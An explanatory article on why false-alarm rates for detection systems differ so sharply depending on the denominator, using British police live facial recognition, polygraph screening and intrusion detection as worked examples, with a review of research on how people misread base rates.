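# How the choice of denominator produces opposite error rates for the same detection system

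## The two ways to count a false alarm

Detection systems search many people or items for a few targets. Police forces use them to look for wanted people in crowds, and some cities use them to pick out gunfire from street noise. Internet companies scan messages for images of child abuse, and AI companies scan conversations for attempts to misuse their models. All of these systems sometimes flag the wrong person or thing. One common error rate divides these false alarms by everything the system scanned, and another divides them by the alerts it raised. When targets are rare, the two rates can differ a thousandfold, so an operator and a critic can publish very different error rates for the same system without either making an arithmetic mistake.

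On 27 February 2020, London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at Oxford Circus. Cameras on a van scanned passing faces, and software alerted officers when a face looked similar enough to one on a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police were looking for. According to police figures reported by Dearden (2020) in *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London*, the system scanned 8,600 faces against a watchlist of almost 7,300 people and raised eight alerts. One was right and led to the arrest of a 35-year-old woman wanted for failing to appear in court over a serious assault. The other seven were wrong, and officers questioned five innocent people as a result.

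The seven mistakes give an error rate of 0.08% when divided by the 8,600 faces, and 87.5% when divided by the eight alerts. Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against police facial recognition, prints both rates in its account of the day, and neither side disputes the underlying counts.

The technology has improved a good deal since the 2020 operation. According to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), cameras at the same junction captured about 50,465 faces on 23 July 2026, and the software raised 12 alerts, none of which the force counted as false. The 2020 figures are still better for learning because they are small enough to check by hand and include some false alerts.

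### Four outcomes and five rates

Every scan has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the person is a target and whether the system raises an alert. Here they are with the Oxford Circus numbers.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Correct alert: 1 | False alarm: 7 |
| No alert | Miss: unknown | Correct silence: unknown |

The police could fill in the top row because they had only eight alerts to check. Nobody checked the other 8,592 faces. Almost all of them must have belonged to people who were not wanted, but the total would also include any wanted person the software failed to recognise, and no record of the day could reveal the miss.

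"Alert" here means the software's signal before any person has judged it. At Oxford Circus, officers looked at each possible match and decided whether to approach, which is probably why they questioned only five innocent people after seven false alarms. Big Brother Watch's *71% of facial recognition misidentifications resulted in police stopping* (2020) got its headline figure by dividing those five people by the seven false alarms. The fraction is valid, but it depends as much on the officers' decisions as on the software.

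The table gives five rates. Below, "innocent" means only that a person or item is not what the system is meant to detect.

| Rate | Calculation | Question | Oxford Circus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-scan error rate | False alarms ÷ everyone scanned | How likely is an innocent passer-by to be flagged? | 0.08% |
| Per-alert error rate | False alarms ÷ all alerts | How likely is a flagged person to be innocent? | 87.5% |
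| Precision | Correct alerts ÷ all alerts | How likely is a flagged person to be a target? | 12.5% |
| Recall | Correct alerts ÷ all targets scanned | How many of the targets does the system catch? | Unknown |
| Base rate | All targets scanned ÷ everyone scanned | How rare are the targets? | At least 1 in 8,600 |

The questions in the top two rows use nearly the same words, and people often confuse them. Nearly everyone who plays in an orchestra can read music, but very few people who can read music play in an orchestra. Similarly, very few innocent people at Oxford Circus set off an alert, yet most of the people who set one off were innocent. Someone who takes 0.08% to be the chance that the police had the wrong person underestimates that chance by a factor of about a thousand, since there was one alert for every 1,075 faces. Someone who takes "87.5% wrong" to mean that the cameras misidentified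 most of the crowd overlooks the 8,592 faces that triggered no alert.

The per-scan error rate also does not depend on the number of correct alerts. In an invented case from Big Brother Watch, a system scans 100,000 people, raises 17 false alarms and finds nobody, yet its per-scan error rate is only 0.017%. The per-alert error rate does not depend on the size of the crowd. Seven wrong alerts out of eight would give 87.5% even if only 800 people had walked past, although each innocent person's risk of being flagged would then have been more than ten times higher. The per-alert rate is also undefined on a day with no alerts, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Dearden reports such a day, 11 February 2020 in Stratford, east London, when the cameras scanned 4,600 faces and the software raised no alerts, so the per-scan error rate was zero.

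### Counting the targets that got away

Recall is hard to calculate because it depends on how many targets walked past the cameras, including those the system missed, and nobody knows that number on an ordinary day in the street. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for British forces, gives the only way around this. The police add known people, such as their own staff, to a special watchlist, have them walk past the cameras, and count how often the system picks them out. The guidance calls the result the true recognition rate.

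Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested police facial recognition on a large scale for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In July and August 2022, volunteers mixed with the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff, and the researchers later ran the video against a watchlist that included the volunteers' faces. At its default setting, the software recognised them on 89% of their passes. Earlier versions had recognised about 72%, with roughly one false alarm for every 1,000 innocent people who passed.

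That older figure gives a rough idea of what may be missing from the Oxford Circus table. If the system caught about 72% of the listed people who walked by, one correct alert fits best with one or two such people in the crowd. An estimate from a single detection is uncertain, and there could easily have been three or four. Any of those numbers would still mean a base rate well under one in a thousand.

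### Dividing by the innocent or by everyone

Strictly defined, the per-scan false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of innocent people scanned, excluding targets. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses this definition. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, a summary of the same work, presents the measure as whether the system would wrongly identify someone who has no photograph on the watchlist.

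The strict version is easy to measure in a test. The laboratory reused the 2022 video, in which 401 volunteers had each walked past the cameras about ten times, with a barcode on their badges to log the passes. The researchers also ran the video against a watchlist that left out the volunteers, so any match had to be a false alarm. At a similarity threshold that some police deployments have used, there were seven false alarms in just under 4,000 passes, which the laboratory gives as a rate of 0.17%. The watchlist in that run held 180,000 images, far more than any police deployment had used. For a list of 18,000, the laboratory expects about a tenth of that rate, or one false alarm in 5,700 passes.

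On the street, the police cannot tell how many of the people who triggered no alert were on the watchlist, so they divide false alarms by everyone who passes through the cameras' zone. The College of Policing defines its false alert rate this way and advises that it should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios.

The choice of denominator hardly matters when targets are rare. If the woman officers arrested at Oxford Circus was the only listed person there, the strict rate is 7 in 8,599 and the police rate is 7 in 8,600, and both come to 0.0814%. If 86 listed people had walked by, one in every hundred, the strict rate would have been 0.0822%. In general, the police rate equals the strict rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so a base rate of 1% makes the police rate 1% smaller than the strict rate. The two differ much only when targets are common. If half the crowd had been on the watchlist,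 the strict rate would have been 0.16%, double the police rate.

The total number of faces seen is a bigger source of error. The Metropolitan Police's table labels this count as an estimate. One person can also produce more than one record, for instance by appearing on two cameras, and the laboratory had to merge such duplicates by hand before it could calculate anything. The per-alert rate has a small practical advantage because alerts are few and officers can count them exactly.

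The names of these rates don't reliably show which denominator was used. The College of Policing and the National Physical Laboratory both treat "false alert rate" and "false positive identification rate" as synonyms, but they use different denominators. Big Brother Watch uses "false match rate" for the share of alerts that were wrong, which it puts at 89.9% for South Wales Police. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a reported rate.

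### Why overall accuracy says little

A single accuracy figure does not settle the matter. In the textbook sense, accuracy is the share of all scans that ended correctly, including those that correctly raised no alert. If the system missed nobody at Oxford Circus, it got 8,593 of 8,600 faces right, an accuracy of 99.92%.

An unplugged camera in its place would raise no false alarms, and its only mistake would be missing the woman. It would be right 8,599 times out of 8,600, or 99.99%, so by this measure it would score higher than the working camera.

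This has little to do with the particular numbers. Any real misses count against both systems equally, because the dead camera would have missed those people too. The systems differ only in their alerts. Each correct alert puts the working system one ahead and each false alarm puts it one behind, so it is more accurate only if more than half of its alerts are right. Below that point, the dead camera scores higher, however valuable the few real finds may be. Even above it, accuracy is almost useless for comparing systems, because with targets this rare they all score over 99.9%. Accuracy also counts questioning an innocent shopper and overlooking a violent fugitive as equal mistakes, which very few people on either side of the argument would accept.

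People use "accuracy" even more loosely in public debate. The College of Policing uses it to mean recall and the per-scan error rate together, while Big Brother Watch measures inaccuracy by the per-alert error rate.

### Who quotes which figure

Operators mostly publish the per-scan rate, while campaigners mostly publish the per-alert rate. The Metropolitan Police's table has a column for the per-scan rate, but readers have to work out the per-alert rate from the other columns. On 9 January 2026, in Croydon, south London, the system scanned about 7,720 faces and produced nine alerts, one of them false. The table lists the per-scan rate as 0.01%, and the per-alert rate was 11%. Journalists use either rate, and sometimes both. In February 2020, The Independent reported that the force's trials had wrongly identified people more than 90% of the time, and in the same article quoted a spokesperson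 who put the chance of a false alert at 0.1%.

Each side tends to cite the rate that favors its case, but the two rates are also useful to people in different positions. A shopper deciding whether to mind the cameras has reason to ask for the per-scan rate. An officer about to stop someone needs the per-alert rate, and so does the person about to be stopped.

Knowing a system's false alarm rate per face scanned is not enough to guess its rate per alert, or the reverse. The Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% for a year in which the cameras scanned more than three million faces. The British Transport Police also had a rate of 0.0003%, with one false alert from over 330,000 faces scanned at London stations, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*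 (2026). But the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts were among 2,077 alerts in total (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*), so about one alert in 200 was wrong. The British Transport Police's only alert was false, so its error rate per alert was 100%.

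## How rarity and the threshold drive the two rates apart

The gap between the London police forces' per-alert error rates also comes from differences in how common the targets were in each crowd and how many of them the software caught.

### From one rate to the other

Call the base rate p, the recall r and the false positive rate f, where f is the strict version that divides by innocent people only. Out of N scans, pN are targets, and the system flags prN of them. The other (1 − p)N are innocent, and the system flags (1 − p)fN of those. Divide the false alarms by all the alerts, and N cancels:

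per-alert error rate = (1 − p)f ÷ ((1 − p)f + pr)

Suppose a system scans 100,000 people. It catches 90% of targets and flags 0.1% of innocent people, the highest false alert rate that the College of Policing advises in most scenarios.

| Base rate | Targets in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alarms | Per-alert error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 10% |
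| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 99% |

The software is the same in every row. The number of correct alerts falls tenfold from each row to the next, but the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everyone is innocent in all but the top row. An operator who published the per-scan rate would report 0.09% for the top row and 0.10% for all the others.

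Half the alerts are wrong when false alarms equal correct alerts, or (1 − p)f = pr. For rare targets 1 − p is almost 1, so the break-even point is f ≈ pr. With one target in 1,000 and 90% recall, that is 0.09%, and the false positive rate of the system in the table is just above it. The rate would have to be about a ninth of pr, or 0.01%, for only one alert in ten to be wrong. If the target appears once in a million scans, a system needs a false positive rate of roughly one in a million for half its alerts to be right.

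Better recall helps little. If the system in the 1-in-1,000 row caught every target, the per-alert error rate would fall only from 53% to 50%. Halving f instead would lower it to 36%.

Intrusion detection systems search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Stefan Axelsson (1999) went against the prevailing view by arguing, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that false alarms were the limiting factor for these systems. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are attacks. A detector that catches both attacks and flags one innocent event in 100,000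 raises about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it catches only 70% of attacks, 58% of its alarms are right. A detector that catches both attacks but flags one innocent event in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms are right.

A security officer might barely have time to check 100 false alarms a day, and Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep checking them. No experiments had tested this in computer security, but research on power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before that point, when half its alarms were false. Several detectors with published test results had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for the hypothetical office, although some that looked for signatures of known attacks came close to an acceptable rate. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for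 IT Security Breaches*, proposed rules for waiting before responding, on the grounds that acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms should be measured against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not the number of false alarms that could possibly occur, which amounts to choosing a denominator. Axelsson also concedes that ten records per event was chosen for convenience. Counted per log record, one false alarm a day would be a rate of one in a million instead of one in 100,000, though the officer would still get one false alarm a day.

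### What the threshold does

A detection system usually gives each scan a score and issues an alert when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes both correct alerts and false alarms, and how many of each depends on how much the scores of targets and innocent people overlap.

With a poor test, the overlap is large. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed lie detectors for the US Department of Energy, which screened staff at its laboratories for spies. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research supported. It then considered two thresholds.

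| Setting | Spies who fail the test | Loyal staff who fail | False positive rate | Per-alert error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 16% | 99.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 0.4% | 95% |

The strict setting classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies, and clearing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9%. Compared with the sensitive setting, the strict one produces 98% fewer false alarms but detects only a quarter as many spies, and 39 of the 41 people it flags are loyal. The council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It allowed that the test might deter spies or prompt confessions, because those effects depend on what employees believe about the machine.

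Facial recognition scores separate people on the watchlist from everyone else far better. The National Physical Laboratory ran its 2022 street video through the Corsight software at a range of thresholds. The first three columns below come from its report, with the false positive rates scaled to a watchlist of 18,000 images. The other columns apply the formula to a crowd of 100,000, assuming for illustration that one person in 1,000 is on the list.

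| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Per-alert error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 94 | 120 | 56% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 92 | 53 | 36% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 89 | 18 | 16% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 87 | 5 | 5% |

If the threshold is raised from 45 to 60, the system misses seven more targets and wrongly flags about 115 fewer innocent people. In this range, each rise of about 3.5 points halves the false alerts, so adjusting the threshold is the easiest way for an operator to reduce them. The false-alert figure in the bottom row is uncertain because it is based on only two false alerts in the whole test. At 63, the laboratory recorded no false alerts, and recall was 83.1%.

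Even at the high threshold of 60, about 85% of alerts would be wrong if only one person in 100,000 were on the list. Raising the threshold improves both error rates, and the only drawback is lower recall, which cannot be measured in an ordinary street deployment.

### List length and location

A watchlist of 10,000 gives each passer-by 10,000 chances to resemble somebody. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from the US standards agency, sets out the usual model. If m is the chance that the software matches two different people, and it compares each face separately with N people on a list, then

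f = 1 − (1 − m)^N, or about N × m when m is very small.

With m at one in ten million, a list of 10,000 gives a false positive rate of about one in 1,000. Computer Weekly reported the laboratory's figures for the NEC software that two British forces were using. At the same threshold, there was one false match in 6,000 people with a list of 10,000 images and one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. The rule doesn't hold for every algorithm. NIST notes that a significant minority search in some other way, and some of these adjust their scores so that f stays the same as the list grows.

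The effect of a longer list on the per-alert error rate depends on who the police add. At the threshold of 55 in the table above, there are 89 correct alerts and 18 false alarms. If the police double the list with people just as likely to walk past, both numbers double and the per-alert error rate stays at 16%, but each innocent passer-by is twice as likely to trigger a false alarm. If they instead add people who are unlikely to walk past, such as those who live at the other end of the country, only the false alarms double. The per-alert error rate then rises to about 28%, and the risk to each innocent passer-by still doubles.

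Location affects the per-alert error rate mainly through the base rate. In the first table, moving the same cameras from a street where one person in 1,000 is wanted to one where one in 100 is wanted cuts the per-alert error rate from 53% to 10%. The per-scan rate would not change noticeably.

This is also why f carries over between sites better than the per-alert rate does. The false positive rate depends on the software, the threshold, the list and the kind of innocent people who walk by, but not on how many targets are among them. A laboratory can measure it on volunteers, and a police force can expect a similar rate on a comparable street. A per-alert rate also depends on the base rate at the place and on the day it was measured. If a force measured a per-alert rate of 10% in a busy drug market and assumed it would hold in a quiet suburb, it could find that most of its alerts there were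 wrong, even with the same settings.

But f does not stay exactly the same from one setting to another, partly because image quality varies. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, a 2026 paper on face searches, compared four levels of image quality against an unchanged list and found that the usual measures varied by tens of percentage points. Its fixed threshold accepted only 1–2% of one class of degraded images. The paper concludes that no single threshold works across all levels of quality, and the right one for a deployment depends on conditions its operators cannot know in advance. The experiments used lists much smaller than many real ones, so it is unclear how far this holds at full scale. Recall also varied, from 84% to 93% across the five British deployments in the National Physical Laboratory test, though a change of that size alters the per-alert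 rate by only a few points.

The false alert rate also depends on who is in the crowd. In the same test, at a lenient threshold of 40 and with a list of 180,000, volunteers in their twenties set off false alerts on 5.5% of their passes, compared with 0.9% for those in their early forties and older. A system tuned on an older crowd could therefore do noticeably worse on a younger one. A few individuals can also cause most of the false alerts. At threshold 45, 27 of the 401 volunteers set off all 48 false alerts, and at 55, three people set off all seven. Someone who looks like a person on the list will set off the alarm repeatedly, and a test with few volunteers may include several such people or none. NIST adds that who is on the list matters as much as who is in the crowd, since the software confuses some pairs of people more readily than others.

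### Review as a second test

The arithmetic treats the person who checks an alert as a second test, applied to whatever got through the first.

In the earlier system with 90 correct alerts and 100 false alarms, 53% of alerts are wrong. If reviewers reject 90% of the false alarms and keep 95% of the correct alerts, ten false alarms and about 86 correct alerts remain, and the per-alert error rate falls to about 10%. Recall drops from 90% to 85.5%, because the reviewers reject a few real targets and cannot recover those the software never flagged. In the formula, this review multiplies f by 0.1 and r by 0.95. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the same reviewers would leave ten false alarms for every 0.86 correct alerts, and 92% of approved alerts would still be wrong.

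Multiplying in this way assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. If a force found that its reviewers rejected 90% of random pairs of strangers, it could use that figure only if the pairs the software gets wrong were no harder for a human than any others. They probably are harder, because the software selects the innocent people who look most like someone on the list, and a human is also likely to confuse these people. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites studies in which the best wrong match became more similar to the searched face as the list grew, while the scores of true matches hardly changed. So a longer list produces more false alarms and makes them harder to reject. Measuring reviewers on the software's own false alarms avoids the assumption.

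Reviewers who know what the machine decided may also accept its decision. If they approve half of the alerts without examining them and judge the other half as carefully as before, 55 false alarms remain instead of ten, and the per-alert error rate is about 38%. If they approve every alert unexamined, the rate returns to 53%. Reviewers can instead reject too many alerts. Axelsson's security officer starts dismissing real alarms after weeks of false ones, and review then reduces recall.

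Police in the United States detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false face match, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false face matches in the country by March 2026. Neither error rate can be calculated from this count without a total number of searches or arrests to divide it by.

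The polygraph had no good follow-up test to separate the eight spies from the 1,598 loyal employees. The National Research Council noted that doctors also screen for uncommon diseases with imperfect tests, but they can then give patients who test positive a more accurate test, which is usually more invasive or expensive. The council advised that, if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against the employee.

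### How people read these numbers

A police force's false alert rate, such as 0.1%, is one of the three numbers needed to calculate the per-alert rate. In decades of psychology experiments, most people given all three have still got the per-alert rate wrong.

In the standard exercise on breast cancer screening, one woman in a hundred has cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but in a 1982 study by David Eddy, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%. They gave a figure close to the recall, which is much the same mistake as reading the per-scan error rate as the chance that an alert is wrong.

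Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, suspected that people made these errors because the facts were given as percentages. They gave the same facts as counts instead. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and eight of those test positive, as do 95 of the 990 without it. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, and the reader never has to use the base rate. Sixty students at the University of Salzburg worked through 15 such problems, writing down their reasoning. They reasoned correctly 16% or 28% of the time with percentages, depending on how many steps the problem left to them, and 46% or 50% of the time with counts. The most common error was to multiply the base rate by the recall and leave out the false alarms.

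Professionals also improved with whole numbers. In a follow-up with physicians, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46% of answers were correct in this format, which helped in all four diagnostic tasks. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports an increase from 19.7% to 38.8% correct among business managers.

Later work supports the direction of the effect but is less encouraging about its size. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which average success was 4% with probabilities and 24% with whole numbers. It found that many of the people who failed with whole numbers had turned the counts back into probabilities, as German schools teach, and then failed to solve the problem. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested 342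 American college students and found that whole numbers helped mainly the highly numerate ones.

*When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports the weakest results for whole numbers, from seven experiments with 4,909 adults. With the wording that earlier studies had used, only 1% to 4% of people solved the whole-number version, and in the first experiment they did no better than people who got percentages. The researchers then rewrote the text without changing the numbers. "12 of every 15 such women" became 12 women out of the 15 carrying a child with Down syndrome, and the sentence on false alarms began "In addition to those 12 women", to show readers that they had to add. Between 10% and 28% then got it right. When the researchers presented the calculation as a bare arithmetic problem, 87% solved it, so people could evidently do the calculation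 once they knew which one they needed.

The setting probably explains part of the gap between Salzburg's 46% and these figures. The students spent more than an hour on their first 15 problems, while the adults in Sirota's first experiment filled in a three-minute online questionnaire for 30 pence. Someone skimming a news story about police cameras is surely closer to the questionnaire respondents. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review the field in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* and put typical accuracy with whole numbers at 20% to 50%. They also find that training and diagrams raise accuracy, and that people can learn to solve these problems in percentages too.

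## Live facial recognition by British police

British police forces have been scanning faces in public since 2015. By 2025, ten forces had done so 613 times and scanned 13.3 million faces, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (2025), and about three-quarters of each total came from 2024 and 2025. False alerts outnumbered correct ones every year from 2017 to 2020, but the reverse has been true every year since 2022. The argument over error rates began when most alerts were false, and each side kept using the same denominator after the results improved.

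### From watchlist to arrest

The Metropolitan Police must compile the watchlist for each deployment no more than 24 hours beforehand. At a crime hotspot, the force's policy allows officers to list people wanted by the courts, people suspected of serious crimes or of the kinds of offence common in the area, and people under court orders who could be arrested for breaching them, such as registered sex offenders. The last group matters when critics count arrests.

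The software converts each passing face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares it with the template of everyone on the list. As Garbett (2026) explains in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system alerts an officer if the score is above the threshold. If no score is high enough, the system immediately deletes the template and blurs the face on the officers' screens.

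Two human steps follow. In the first, which the policy calls adjudication, officers compare the two images and consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a mistake. In the second, an officer approaches the person and tries to establish who they are. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) quotes the policy. Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, although "the general expectation" is that officers will approach the person if the match passes their check. An alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention, and officers should make further enquiries first.

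The software, the officers comparing images, and the officer on the pavement can each be wrong, and each stage has its own error rate. Much of the dispute has come from people quoting one stage's error rate as if it belonged to another.

### Cardiff, 2017

South Wales Police first used live facial recognition on a large scale in the week of the Champions League football final, which Cardiff hosted on 3 June 2017. The software raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false. That is 93% of the alerts, though press reports usually gave 92%. The force blamed poor photographs supplied by Uefa, Interpol and other partners, and said it had arrested nobody because of a false alert.

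Reports often compare the 2,297 false alerts with the 170,000 people who came to the city for the match. Dividing the first number by the second gives an error rate of 1.35% per visitor, not per scan. Nobody knows how many of the visitors walked past a camera. Some probably passed several times and others never, and the cameras also scanned Cardiff residents. If the cameras scanned 50,000 faces, the per-scan rate was 4.6%, and if they scanned a million, it was 0.23%.

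Although the number of faces scanned is missing, the system almost certainly also did badly on the per-scan rate, the measure police prefer. The cameras would have had to scan 2.3 million faces for that rate to fall to the 0.1% that national guidance now advises, which is hard to believe for one week in a city of Cardiff's size.

Cardiff also raised South Wales Police's overall share of false alerts for years. Big Brother Watch (2023) counted 2,825 false alerts among the force's 3,140. If that total includes the week of the final, as its size suggests, more than three-quarters of the alerts came from a single event. In that case, 79% of the other 670 alerts were false, which is still terrible but well below the 90% for the whole record.

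### Forty-two alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, academics working with a human rights project at the University of Essex, watched the last six from the control rooms and spoke to the officers making stops. They recorded 46 alerts in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) and judged 42 of them suitable for analysis.

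| What happened to the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers compared the images and rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person and lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| An identity check showed that the match was wrong | 14 |
| An identity check showed that the match was right | 8 |

The *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* found that matches were "verifiably correct" on eight of 42 occasions, or 19%. Headlines called the system wrong in 81% of cases. But nobody had checked 20 of the other 34 alerts against an identity document, so the 81% figure is correct only if all 20 were wrong.

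| Assumption about the 20 unchecked alerts | Wrong alerts | Per-alert error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All were wrong | 34 of 42 | 81% |
| The 16 rejected were wrong and the 4 lost were right | 30 of 42 | 71% |
| All were right | 14 of 42 | 33% |
| Leave them out | 14 of 22 | 64% |

The third row is theoretically possible but implausible, because it would mean that officers rejected 16 correct matches while accepting 14 false ones. Fussey and Murray described a presumption among officers in favour of intervening, which makes them unlikely to have rejected many correct matches. The 16 rejected alerts were therefore probably nearly all wrong. Whether the software correctly matched the four people lost in the crowd is unknown, so its per-alert error rate was most likely between 71% and 81%. The "four out of five" figure is at the top of that range but roughly right.

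The 64% in the bottom row covers only alerts that officers had already accepted. It is therefore the combined error rate of the software and the officers, and it gives the chance that a person police stopped was the wrong person. Big Brother Watch quotes this figure and correctly describes it as a share of the matches that led to a stop.

The Metropolitan Police's own count was no more favourable. In the list of the force's deployments that Big Brother Watch published in 2023, the entries for these six trials add up to 46 alerts, eight true and 38 false. The 38 must include the rejected alerts, the people lost in the crowd and the four alerts that Fussey and Murray set aside, so the force was then counting unconfirmed alerts as false.

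Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball of the Metropolitan Police complained that the report's tone was negative and unbalanced, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The force preferred to divide the errors by all the faces the system had processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. With 34 to 38 errors, that implies roughly 35,000 faces. Some alerts were never checked, but counting only the 14 proven mistakes would lower the rate to about 0.04%, and both rates sound tiny.

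### What each side has in its favour

The police argue that a measure of the software should not change with the number of wanted people who happen to walk past, but the per-alert rate does. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police and nationally, also points to the large majority of people the system leaves alone. They are "allowed to go peacefully on their way", Chiswick told Policing Insight, in an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*.

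Big Brother Watch replies with its hypothetical crowd of 100,000, in which every alert is wrong but the published per-scan error rate still looks excellent. This objection is serious when police rely on the alerts to justify stopping people. In 2018 and 2019, only about one alert in four or five was right, which the 0.1% rate did not show.

The per-scan rate also doesn't show the number of false alerts, which depends on how many faces are scanned. A rate of 0.1% produced a few dozen false alerts in the six trials. The Metropolitan Police scanned over three million faces in the year to September 2025, which would have meant more than 3,000 false alerts at the same rate. The force used the cameras three times in 2020 and 231 times in 2025, according to Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using them.

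Part of the disagreement would remain even if both sides accepted the same denominator, because it is about whether scanning itself is harmful, which no error rate can settle. Garbett compares being scanned to standing in an identification parade, and objects that the police treat everyone in the street as a possible suspect. On that view, the harm happens when the camera reads the face, so even a system that never made a mistake would harm millions of people. Chiswick's point about people going on their way implies the opposite, that a scan without an alert is close to no interference at all.

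### Better software, then a higher threshold

The threshold on the force's NEC software was 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024. The force raised it to 0.62 on 11 July 2024 and to 0.64 on 25 July, where it has stayed. These values are on NEC's own scale, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the match is right, and it cannot be compared with the 55 or 60 on Corsight's scale.

Much of the improvement came before the force raised the threshold. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, seven of eight alerts were wrong at 0.6. Big Brother Watch lists 19 alerts from deployments between January 2022 and May 2023, also at 0.6, of which three (16%) were wrong. Over those years the force moved to a newer version of the software, which recognised more people in tests and made fewer false matches. The numbers are small, and Big Brother Watch adds that its observers saw people trigger alerts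 without being stopped, and that the force sometimes recorded these matches as correct without checking.

Even so, the same page gives 85% as the headline figure, because it includes every alert since 2016. Notting Hill Carnival in 2017 accounted for 95 of the 150 false alerts. The lifetime figure is a fair record of how police use of the system had affected people by May 2023, but a poor guide to how the system would perform the following week.

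From its 2023 test, the National Physical Laboratory predicted that police using the 0.6 threshold and a list of 10,000 images would get one false match in 6,000 people. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports Fussey's objection that the force's public claims about the test depend on "just seven false matches". He was disputing the claim that the software treats ethnic groups alike, but so few false matches also make the overall rate uncertain. A count of seven would be unsurprising if the true average were anywhere from three to 14, so a rate calculated from it could be out by a factor of two in either direction.

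The system raised fewer false alerts per face on the street than forecast. Holgate and Farbey give both error rates for the period from 1 January to 10 September 2024, when the system raised one false alert for every 33,435 faces and 2.1% of all alerts were false. The threshold was 0.6 for most of that period, and the lists held more than 10,000 names, so the forecast was one false alert for every 6,000 faces or slightly worse. The higher thresholds used in the last weeks explain some of the gap. Some of it may also come from the way the two counts are made. The laboratory knew every volunteer's identity, whereas on the street a false alert is recorded only if somebody decides that it was false. The police count of faces can also include the same person more than once.

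From 11 September to the end of 2024 there were 453 alerts, and the force counted none as false. If 2.1% of alerts had still been wrong, the chance of seeing no false alerts would have been less than one in 10,000, so something had changed. But the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%.

The higher threshold is the obvious explanation, but a new policy may also have contributed. On 11 September 2024 the force changed its rules on where it could deploy and whom it could put on a watchlist. The judges' two periods divide at that date, not at the date the threshold changed, so the figures cannot separate the two effects.

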